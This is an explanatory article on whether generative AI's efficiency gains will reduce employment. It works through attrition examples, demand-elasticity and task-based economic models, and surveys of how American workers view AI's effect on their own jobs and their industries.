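# Will AI efficiency gains shrink employment? What workers expect and what the productivity evidence shows

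## The fear that efficiency will shrink employment

Generative AI is software that learns from very large collections of human work to produce text, computer code, images and other material on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, office workers and programmers have taken up such tools for drafting, searching, summarising and coding, and economists have been studying the effect on employment. Much of the public argument is about whether whole occupations, such as translation or paralegal work, will survive. A less discussed worry is that occupations will survive but employ fewer people. If AI lets each person in a team of ten do more, the employer may find that nine can handle the work and decide not to replace the next person who leaves.

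The claim is that AI lets each person complete more work, that employers do not want enough extra work done to offset this, and that they therefore employ fewer people than they would have without AI. Total jobs may fall, or they may only grow more slowly than they otherwise would. The term "labour-market contraction" covers both outcomes, and both can happen without any dismissals.

Many workers seem to expect AI to shrink employment. In *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) found that in December 2025, 10% of American workers worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. Some arithmetic shows that the gap between these figures need not come from wishful thinking that job losses will happen to somebody else.

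### A team of 100

A department of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week works 4,000 hours in all. If AI tools save each person 5% of their time, or two hours a week, and the company wants the same output as before, it needs 3,800 hours a week, which is 95 people.

Suppose twelve people retire, move or take other jobs in a typical year, and the manager usually replaces them all. This year the manager hires only seven. With AI's help, the work of the five unfilled jobs takes 38 hours a week each, or 190 hours in total, and the other 95 employees can cover it because each has two spare hours a week. The company ends the year with five fewer jobs, although it has dismissed no one and everyone still works a 40-hour week.

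Economists call this kind of shrinkage, where people leave and the employer does not replace them, attrition. Headcount, the number of people a firm, occupation or industry employs at a given time, has fallen by 5%. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked (or per job, where statisticians count only jobs), has risen by 5.3%, because 95 people now produce what 100 did. Hiring has fallen by 42%, from twelve to seven, which leaves far fewer openings for people applying that year, even though existing staff might barely notice the change. If AI saves no further time, hiring recovers the next year because the manager replaces leavers as usual, and headcount stays at 95.

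The example is set up so that every hour saved becomes an hour of employment lost, a benchmark case called full conversion. Much of the dispute is over how far real firms fall short of it. The example assumes that the company has no use for more output and that the spare hours are interchangeable. In a real office, they often aren't. For example, if one of the five people who left ran the payroll, 95 colleagues with two free hours each could not simply run it between them.

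Reducing headcount through attrition also depends on people leaving. If only three leave, headcount stays at 97 until someone else does, unless the company dismisses people. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) describes US employers as currently cautious about both adding and cutting staff, and workers as cautious about quitting. It cites an estimate from the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor that about 349,000 fewer people quit each month than their dissatisfaction with their careers would predict. Low turnover slows job losses from saved hours, at least where employers are unwilling to dismiss people.

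### Whose job is lost

A member of this department would have been right to think both "my job is safe" and "there will be fewer jobs here." The example shows the difference between three losses that people often confuse.

Job loss happens to individuals, while a fall in the number of jobs in an occupation or industry is a change in a total. As above, that total can fall without anyone losing a job. People also lose jobs in growing industries, where some employers regularly dismiss workers while others hire. A fall in one occupation or industry doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs in the whole economy. The five people whom the department never hired may be working in a hospital or a school, in which case the economy has as many jobs as before in a different mix. They may well be worse off, though, if they trained for the work they didn't get.

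So a low rate of dismissals is poor evidence that an industry is staying the same size, and we shouldn't conclude that the economy as a whole has fewer jobs just because one industry is shrinking. People writing about AI often make both inferences.

### What a firm can do with the saved hours

Leaving posts empty is only one way the company could respond to having 200 spare hours a week. It could dismiss five people. It could shorten everybody's week to 38 hours, which would reduce the labour it buys but not its headcount. It could hold down pay because the work now takes less skill, or raise it to keep the staff who get most out of the tools. It could sell more, since 100 people working at the new rate produce 5.3% more. Or it could give staff new tasks, such as checking the AI's output or doing work nobody had time for before. Firms presumably combine these responses, so a researcher who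 measures only one can miss most of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that employers cut hiring before they lay off workers. Fortune (2025) reported on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which 23% of service companies expected to hire fewer workers over the following six months, 13% planned layoffs, and 12% expected to hire more. These were plans stated more than a year ago, and they don't show what the companies went on to do.

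Economists call it substitution when AI does work that people did and the firm employs less human labour as a result. They call it task reallocation when AI takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker spends the freed time on others, with hours and headcount unchanged. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. Bracha and colleagues use "task substitution" for a worker who relies on AI for part of the job, whether or not anyone's employment changes. They think such workers likely spend the time they gain on other, possibly more valuable tasks, which would be reallocation as defined here. Substitution and reallocation look the same to a worker at first, because in both cases AI does tasks the worker used to do. The difference appears only later, when the firm decides how many people to employ.

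Adoption means that a worker or firm actually uses AI or spends money on it. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, similarly defines the adoption of automation as its deployment in real work activities, which determines how much of the technical potential an organisation captures. An occupation can have high potential but very little adoption. Researchers express this potential as an exposure score, which estimates how far AI could do, or is doing, an occupation's tasks. Many studies use exposure as a stand-in for adoption because it is much easier to estimate.

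### AI and American jobs in late 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a user's task over many steps by operating a browser and other programs. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can, among other things, fill in forms, update customer records, organise calendars, research online, draft summaries, and build and check websites. Agents can also complete long software tasks. The nonprofit METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models complete some that would take a human expert about a working week. The models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research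 group Epoch AI tried giving its own office work to six models, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the output of the best two met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models did not reach the employee standard either. Progress is still fast. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the paid professional on 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released.

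Work that is two-thirds right can't replace an employee, but it may well save one some time, even after finding and fixing the mistakes. Efficiency gains could therefore shrink employment with AI at its present level, so this fear deserves separate treatment from the fear of replacement. Epoch itself now partly automates one step, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right in one try. It is unclear whether Epoch will want fewer designers (substitution) or the same designers doing other things (reallocation), and the same question applies to employment more broadly.

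None of this has produced mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the rate is a weak test of the claim, because it doesn't count people as unemployed if they stop looking for work or if they miss out on one job and find another.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate of how many white-collar jobs were never created. Researchers at RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, and at the Burning Glass Institute extended the 2005–19 trend in white-collar employment to the present. The trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million. The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place." AI is one possible cause, but the researchers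 also name higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy pandemic-era hiring. The pre-pandemic trend is also a weak guide to what employment in 2026 would have been without AI.

### How to read an estimate

To better estimate what would have happened without AI, researchers most often use difference-in-differences. They compare the change over time in a group that AI affects with the change in a group it affects less. Suppose employment grew by 1% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2026, and by 4% in less exposed ones. The estimated effect is 1 minus 4, or −3 percentage points. The estimate is negative even though employment in the exposed occupations grew, because the method assumes it would have grown by 4% without AI.

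The 3-point estimate depends on that assumption. If high interest rates hit software companies harder than hospitals over the same years, the rates account for some of the 3 points. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before AI arrived, which helps but can't rule out a separate shock that came at the same time as AI. When the line between affected and unaffected groups is blurry, researchers can use a version of the method that allows for degrees of exposure instead of a simple yes or no. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) uses this "continuous-treatment" design.

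The method can also mislead about employment across the whole economy. If the exposed and comparison groups are the same size, and five people who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the exposed group is down five and the comparison group is up five. The gap between them widens by ten, even though total employment has not changed.

Chance also affects the estimate, because a study normally covers a sample of workers or firms, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval around the estimate. If they repeated the study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. If the 95% interval around the estimate of −3 runs from −7 to +1, it includes zero, so the researchers cannot distinguish their estimate from no effect. This is called a null result.

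The interval from −7 to +1 includes both zero and −5, the loss in the department of 100 under full conversion, so the study is compatible with the fear being groundless and with its being entirely correct. Newspapers tend to report a null result as "no effect", which is wrong here. A larger study might find −0.5, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.5. That would also be a null result, but a far more informative one, because it would exclude a loss of 5%. The width of the interval is often more informative than whether the result is "significant". However, the interval accounts only for chance error, and a badly chosen comparison group would shift the whole interval.

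### Where the evidence could come from

Suppose the department of 100 is real and nobody outside the company knows what has happened there. Economic theory gives the conditions under which the company would keep only 95 people instead of expanding its output. Surveys of workers record what the staff expect, and perhaps what they have noticed around them, but do not count jobs. In controlled trials, researchers give AI to some workers and not others to measure whether it saves 5%, 30% or none of the time on a given task, but the trial usually ends long before the next round of hiring. Time-use surveys cover what happens after the time is saved, with workers reporting how they used their two hours.

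Executives know whether they plan to leave the posts empty, but their public statements may not reflect those plans, since blaming AI for a smaller workforce may please investors and alarm staff. Payroll data would show that the department hired seven people instead of the usual twelve, but not why. To find the reason, economists can compare the company with similar ones that did not adopt AI, if they can find any. They can also look at national and industry statistics for signs of whether the five people the department never hired found work elsewhere.

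## Economic theory: when labour saved becomes jobs lost

The department of 100 shrank to 95 because the company had no use for more output. But many companies could sell more if they charged less, and AI may let them cut prices by lowering their costs. If sales rise enough, employment stays level or grows.

### The basic condition

A company needs L = Y/A hours of labour, where Y is its output and A is its labour productivity. For small changes, the percentage change in hours is roughly the percentage change in output minus the percentage change in productivity. If productivity rises by 10%, the company needs fewer hours unless output also rises by about 10%.

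Suppose productivity rises by g per cent. Output responds in three steps:

1. Each unit of output takes about g per cent less labour. If labour makes up a share s of the company's costs, the cost of a unit falls by s × g per cent.
2. The company may pass on only part of the saving. If p is the pass-through, the percentage by which the price falls when costs fall by 1%, then the price falls by p × s × g per cent.
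3. Customers buy more at the lower price. If e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%, then output rises by e × p × s × g per cent.

Subtracting the g per cent of labour saved gives:

change in employment ≈ (e·p·s − 1) × g

Employment grows if e·p·s is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. In the department of 100, e·p·s was zero, so all the labour saved became jobs lost.

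With s = 0.6 and p = 0.8, a productivity gain of 10% lowers costs by 6% and the price by 4.8%. If e is 1.5, customers buy 7.2% more and employment falls by 2.8%. If e is 2.5, they buy 12% more and employment rises by 2%. The break-even elasticity is 1/(0.8 × 0.6), or about 2.1. The formula is an approximation for small gains, but a full calculation barely changes these results.

Elastic demand, which economists define as e above 1, is not always enough to protect jobs. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived 1 as the threshold for an industry in which labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so that s and p both equal 1. With more realistic values, employment can fall even when demand is elastic, as in the example above where e is 1.5.

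The formula depends on several other assumptions. Wages stay the same. Hours per worker also stay the same, so total hours and jobs move together. The company uses the same amount of every other input per unit of output, so it doesn't buy extra software to replace people outright. AI is free, though in reality subscription fees reduce the saving. Product quality doesn't change, and neither does anything else that shifts demand, such as customers' incomes. The gain applies equally to all the company's workers.

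That last assumption matters a lot for office work. Suppose AI helps only a bank's programmers, whose pay makes up 5% of its costs. A 10% gain in their productivity lowers the bank's prices by just 0.4%. Even with an elasticity of 2.5, the bank does only 1% more business, so it needs 9% fewer programmers. Their jobs are safe only if the bank wants more software per customer now that software is cheaper. The formula rules this out because it fixes the mix of inputs. For programmers, in-house lawyers and analysts, how much more code, advice and analysis their employer wants probably matters more than how much more its customers buy.

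### The Jevons paradox and saturated demand

The Jevons paradox occurs when efficiency increases demand for a resource so much that its total use rises. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies the idea to lawyers. If AI makes a lawyer ten times more productive, legal services become cheaper, more people use them, and the world may need more lawyers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that this effect requires both price-elastic demand and a human skill that technology can't easily replace.

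After a tenfold productivity gain, however, the number of lawyers would hold steady only if clients wanted ten times as much legal work. The demand elasticity required to keep employment steady also rises with the size of the gain, because rent and other non-labour costs don't shrink. If labour is 60% of costs and firms pass on cost cuts in full, the required elasticity is about 1.7 for a small gain. It is about 3 for a tenfold gain, which cuts costs by only 54%.

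History has examples of both outcomes, sometimes in the same industry. Bessen studied American cotton textiles, steel and cars. In the 19th century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew strongly. In the second half of the 20th century, productivity kept rising but employment collapsed. The number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

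Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is expensive, while curtains are worth buying only when it is cheap. When prices are high, people can't afford many of these uses, so they buy much more after a price cut. Once they have nearly all the cloth they want, another price cut has little effect. By Bessen's rough estimates, the price elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Imports also caused some of the later job losses in textiles and steel by taking a share of the market.

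Faster productivity growth therefore creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, though it also brings saturation sooner. The effect of AI on employment depends on how close demand for each kind of AI-assisted work is to saturation, which nobody has measured well. Demand for payroll processing looks saturated, because a company needs to pay its staff only once a month however cheap the processing becomes. Demand for software written for one small business, which few could afford until recently, may still be elastic, as demand for cotton cloth was in 1810. Bessen noted that employment of paralegals had grown alongside software for searching legal documents, but this was well before generative AI.

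### From one firm to the whole economy

The elasticity also depends on whether one firm or the whole industry cuts its price. If one translation agency adopts AI before its rivals and cuts its price by 4.8%, as in the worked cases, it can take customers from them, so its own elasticity might be 5. Its output then rises by 24% and its employment by 14%. Once every agency has made the same cut, any extra sales must come from people buying more translation in total. If the elasticity for the industry is 1.5, the agencies end up with 2.8% fewer staff, although each could have expected to grow if it looked only at its own prospects. In a study that compares adopting firms with their rivals, this kind of business stealing can look like job creation.

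*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms' incentives to automate. Each firm expects automation to win it market share, but all firms expand equally, so the gains cancel out. Workers who lose their jobs also have less to spend, and each firm ignores most of this lost spending because it falls on other firms. Firms therefore automate more than would be best for them jointly, and better AI makes the excess larger. The paper doesn't conclude that better AI makes people worse off overall, since lower prices also let them buy more.

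Money saved through AI can be spent elsewhere in the economy. Customers who pay less for translation may eat out more often. If the agencies keep the saving as profit instead, their owners can spend or invest it. Low pass-through is therefore bad for translation jobs but not necessarily for employment overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation as first reducing demand for labour in the affected tasks, then possibly raising it elsewhere as the economy grows.

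This is why economists reject the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so whatever machines do leaves less for people. Autor and Thompson (2026) also reject it in *Beyond Job Displacement*, noting that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

But a worker can expect fewer jobs in their own industry without committing this fallacy. They need only believe that demand for what the industry sells won't grow enough to offset the labour saved, which was true of steel for decades. And even though the amount of work in the whole economy isn't fixed, new work may not arrive soon or suit the people who lost their jobs. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising in the Industrial Revolution. Bessen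 notes in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that even without mass unemployment, workers may have to move to new industries and learn new skills.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, estimate how long the wait might be. In their model, an existing business can use AI to cut labour immediately but needs time to find more customers, and new products take time to develop. They simulate a 50% improvement in the efficiency of AI computing and a 25% cut in the basic effort of starting a project. If both changes arrive suddenly, paid hours across the economy fall by 4.6% at once and take about three years to recover. If the efficiency gain instead spreads over seven years, which they think is closer to the actual pace, hours dip by only about 0.2%, which would be almost impossible to see in payroll statistics.

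The long-run result depends on what people do with higher incomes. In the main version, paid hours after 15 years are 0.3% higher than they would have been without the improvement. If people take more of their gains as free time, hours are 0.5% lower, but they are choosing to work less, unlike in the contraction that workers fear.

The model's prediction of job losses has stronger historical support than its prediction of offsetting gains. Esposito and Zhang studied American industries between 1978 and 1998, as computers spread. Firms founded in that period added about 43 million jobs, while older firms lost nearly 6 million. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms had clearly fallen behind in employment by 1982. The estimates suggest that newer firms later made up some of the loss, but are too imprecise to establish it.

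The timing of job losses may also depend on the state of the economy. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists think automation disrupts employment mainly during downturns. Routine jobs' share of American employment fell in each of four downturns (the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and never recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, we can infer little about eventual job losses from a few years without a downturn.

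### Automation and new tasks

The basic condition assumes that AI makes every hour of work more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that automation instead lets capital (machines and software) take over particular tasks entirely. They model production as a series of tasks, ordered from those where people have the least advantage to those where they have the most. Capital does the tasks up to some boundary, and people do the rest. Automation moves the boundary so that capital does more of the existing tasks, while other innovations add new tasks where people have the greatest advantage.

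They measure demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. The wage bill equals value added (what an industry produces, minus what it buys from others) multiplied by labour's share of that value. Automation affects the wage bill in two opposing ways. The displacement effect lowers labour's share, because capital now does tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises value added, because production has become cheaper, and this increases demand for people in the tasks they still do. New tasks also have a productivity effect, and a reinstatement effect that raises labour's share again.

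Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and pays 60% of it to workers, and automation then reduces their share to 55%. If value added rises by only 5%, the wage bill falls from $60 million to $57.75 million. If it rises by 15%, the wage bill grows to $63.25 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant technologies than about "so-so" ones, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff and was generally considered poor. By this reasoning, an AI tool barely better than the person it replaces could harm workers more than a much better one.

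The mechanisation of American farming shows all of these effects. Between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour across the economy still grew, because activity moved to industry, which paid workers a larger share of its value added and was creating new kinds of factory and office jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect contributed to the growth of the American wage bill per person after the Second World War:

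| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Wage bill per person, all causes | +2.5% | +1.33% |

New tasks almost exactly offset automation in the earlier period, but offset only half of it in the later one. These estimates are indirect, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from falls in labour's share that wages and the price of capital can't explain, and they assume competitive markets. If firms became able to charge higher margins, this would look like displacement too. The estimates also concern the wage bill rather than headcount, and the wage bill can fall through lower pay with no loss of jobs.

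Researchers have already observed some new tasks created by generative AI in Danish workplaces, but the economic model doesn't predict how many there will be.

### Bottlenecks

If AI can do only part of a job, the rest of the job limits how much each worker can produce. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people still do 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% instantly, each worker can produce at most ten times as much as before. If checking the AI's output takes another 10% of the original time, the limit drops to five times.

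*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs in which a failure in one task spoils the others. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the paper's model, the quality of the output is the product of the quality of each task. When AI takes over one task, the worker uses the freed time to do the others better. Suppose a worker does two tasks at a quality of 0.8 each, which gives a result of 0.64. If AI does one of them at 0.7 and the worker, with twice as long for the other, reaches 0.95, the result rises to 0.67. The firm gains even though AI does its task worse than the worker did, and the worker's remaining task has become more valuable.

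Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement in jobs like this because the scores treat tasks as independent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the order of tasks also matters. AI can do consecutive tasks suited to it in one run, but when human tasks separate them, each hand-over takes time. Two jobs with the same exposure score can therefore offer very different savings.

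Not every job has such a bottleneck. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) derives what happens when a worker gets better at one task within a job. If the job requires a set amount of each task, the worker spends less time on that task and more on the others. If tasks can substitute for each other, the worker does more of it, which is a Jevons paradox inside a single job. AI that speeds up a task without taking it over presumably has similar effects.

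Whether the remaining work pays better depends on which tasks AI removes. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both seemed vulnerable to computer automation 40 years ago. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with the difficult ones. Their wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the difficult tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. Their wages fell by 13% and employment rose by 175%.

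In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson give a formal explanation based on who can do the job. When only the difficult tasks are left, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. When only the easy tasks are left, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. They found this pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The inventory clerk example probably overstates it, because online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse work over the same years. Still, the accounting clerks show that workers can become more valuable while their occupation shrinks.

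Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, look at differences between workers in the same occupation. Suppose a job consists of four tasks that take up 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of a worker's time, and AI takes over the first. The others expand in proportion, to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. Someone who was bad at the automated task gains, while someone who got the job because they were good at it loses. In their projections for generative AI, average wages rise in moderately exposed occupations, where people can concentrate on what they do best, and fall in highly exposed ones, where AI takes over what they do best. But every worker in this model works the same fixed amount, so it can't predict whether the number of jobs will fall.

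### If AI does nearly everything

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has stressed both replacement and bottlenecks at different times. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. According to the article, employers would probably stop creating posts and refilling vacant ones before they replaced existing staff. Fortune (2026) reports that he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay.

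By May 2026 Amodei was more hopeful. Lichtenberg reports him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Amodei credited the idea to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, but added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so it could cause major disruption.

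The remark is right about bottlenecks, but jobs could still be lost. If each worker produces ten times as much, the number of jobs holds steady only if customers want ten times the output. The remaining 10% of the work also may not be open to everybody. In a law firm, it may be advising clients and exercising judgement, which partners do, while the newest associates spent their time on the document review that AI has taken over. The forecast about entry-level jobs and the later remark could therefore both be right, for different people in the same firm.

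Autor and Thompson expect AI to open junior programming jobs to people with less technical skill, because it takes over the difficult part of the work, writing code that runs. Entry-level pay should then fall, while employment may grow. That contradicts Amodei's forecast, which has not come true so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but the five-year forecast runs until May 2030.

Bottlenecks also protect workers less as the human share of a job shrinks. When that share falls from 10% to 5%, potential output per worker doubles from ten times the original level to twenty, and at 1% it reaches a hundred. Demand would have to keep up at each step, and the industries Bessen studied suggest that at some point it won't. Bessen acknowledges that if the human share reaches zero, demand no longer protects jobs, because producing more requires no workers. He thought this would remain rare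 for the next ten or twenty years. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. But those earlier machines could each do only a narrow range of tasks, so this record is weaker evidence about AI that can do most office tasks.

The bottleneck may be temporary, too. Autor and Thompson note that teams of humans and computers briefly played better chess than either could alone, until computers improved so much that human help no longer benefited them. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They take seriously the possibility that human labour will eventually lose its scarcity value, leaving most people with nothing to sell.

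*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, the economy automates every task that is essential to growth, so growth no longer depends on human labour. People may still have jobs doing some of the non-essential tasks. Their wages come to depend on how much the computing power needed to do the same work could earn in other uses.

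## Surveys of workers and the public

Whether saving labour leads to job losses depends partly on things workers can see, such as how long a report now takes to write, and partly on things most of them can't, such as how many more reports clients would buy if the price fell. Workers therefore forecast their industry's future with incomplete information. But they often know that a colleague's post has stayed empty well before statisticians do, and their expectations also matter if they change how people save or bargain.

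### The Boston Fed survey

*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10% of American workers fear for their own job, while 60% expect trouble in their industry. Bracha, Hagler and Tang added questions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The survey is conducted online each month with a nationally representative sample of about 1,300 household heads. This sample leaves out many young adults who live with their parents, including some of the people a hiring slowdown would hurt first.

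The share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% in a year. Workers rated how far they agreed that they had this worry, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the share counts those who answered 4 or 5. A broader measure rose from about 11% to 18%. It also includes workers who worried about lower wages and workers who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt to AI.

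Fear of job loss grew in nearly every industry, age group and level of education. The change was most striking among people with doctorates. The share of them who worried about losing their job rose from zero in 2024 to 14% in 2025. Among people with professional degrees, it rose from zero to more than 11%. In *Shaping the Future of Work*, the Boston Fed's report on the survey's first wave, Bracha and Tang (2025) warned that the survey reaches few people with doctorates, so a handful of respondents could account for much of the increase in that group.

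Respondents also said whether they expected AI-related layoffs or a fall in the total number of workers in their industry. Their answers varied widely and did not always match their concern about their own jobs. That concern was highest in consumer services (23%), which includes finance, insurance, real estate and information, followed by leisure services (21%) and firm services (15%). Workers in all three were also more likely than others to expect losses in their industry. In education, only 2% feared for their own job, but 30% expected losses in the industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

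Workers who expect dismissals followed by rehiring give the same answer to the industry question as workers who expect employers to stop replacing people who leave. The 60% is therefore an upper limit on the share who expect their industry to shrink, and nobody knows how many of them were thinking of efficiency gains.

Many respondents also expected AI to create new positions: 54% in firm services, 55% in leisure services and 37% in consumer services. In the first two industries, the percentages expecting losses and new positions add up to more than 100, so some workers must have expected both. Bracha and colleagues conclude that workers expect AI to restructure many jobs but not to eliminate human labour on a large scale. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the survey answers, because a worker who expects ten jobs to disappear and two new ones to appear would also have said yes to both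 questions.

### Why the biggest gainers worry least

For the brief, researchers asked workers with some exposure to AI how strongly they agreed that they had felt more productive since AI arrived. They then estimated how likely workers at each level of agreement were to fear losing their job, controlling for income, location, industry, age, education and gender. They made the same estimate for workers who said they faced new and unmanageable expectations at work.

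| Felt more productive because of AI | Share of these workers | Feared losing their job | Faced unmanageable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagreed | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agreed | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Fear is low among workers who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, and high among those in the middle. Bracha and colleagues think that those who strongly disagreed feel safe because they mostly have jobs in which AI is hard to use, while those who strongly agreed feel safe because they have made it work for their employer. In their view, workers in the middle are using AI for some tasks with little benefit and may feel that they are falling behind. The figures on unmanageable expectations support this explanation.

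This result can be consistent with the argument that AI shrinks teams by making people more productive, even though that argument might suggest that the workers with the largest gains would worry most. A manager who needs only 95 of 100 staff will probably try to keep those who are best with the tools, so being more productive than colleagues can protect a worker's job even as the whole team's gains reduce the number of jobs. The confident 6% may expect to keep their jobs for this reason.

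The hump has other possible explanations. Job security could raise productivity, if senior people with safe jobs get better tools and more time to learn them. Anxious workers may be reluctant to credit AI with any productivity gain. The low figures in the top row could also come partly from respondents who tick "strongly disagree" for every item, and so report no productivity gain, no fear and no new pressure.

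The estimate for the biggest gainers, on the right-hand side of the hump, also depends on very few people. An appendix to a companion Boston Fed brief counts 1,356 workers, apparently from both waves together, of whom 116 were worried about losing their job to AI. Even if the productivity analysis included all 1,356, only about 80 would be in the group who strongly agreed, and the 6.1% of them who were worried would be five people. The difference from the neutral group is probably too large to be chance, but the true share of the biggest gainers who are worried could easily be 10% or more.

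### Other American polls

Several research bodies and pollsters have surveyed people about AI and jobs, and all that asked about both respondents' own jobs and other people's found more pessimism about other people's. The Philadelphia Fed's *It's You, Not Me* (Akana 2026) reports on a survey of 2,632 employed adults around the turn of the year. Of these, 27% agreed that AI was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and 47% disagreed. For the job market overall, 63% agreed and 13% disagreed.

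Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 70% of adults in March 2026 thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Among the 800 employed respondents, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer opportunities (71% and 73%), although current AI tools do far more office work than manual work.

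In the survey with the longest horizon, from June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent said fewer and 5% said more, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In August 2024, 64% had said fewer, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which brought them level with the middle-aged. YouGov (2026) got a similar result in a February poll that did not specify a 20-year period, with 63% expecting fewer American jobs and 7% expecting more.

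Gallup's survey is by far the largest, covering 23,717 employees in February 2026. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Kemp reports that 18% thought AI or automation was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. Among those whose employer had adopted AI, 23% thought so.

| Survey | Effect on own job | Share | Effect on other jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
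| Bracha and colleagues, December 2025 | Worried about losing it to AI | 10% | Layoffs or fewer workers in own industry | 60% |
| Philadelphia Fed, December 2025 to January 2026 | AI is affecting it | 27% | AI is affecting the job market | 63% |
| Kemp, February 2026 | AI or automation likely to eliminate it within five years | 18% | – | – |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Concerned that AI may make it obsolete | 30% | Fewer job opportunities | 70% |
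| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | – | – | Fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% |

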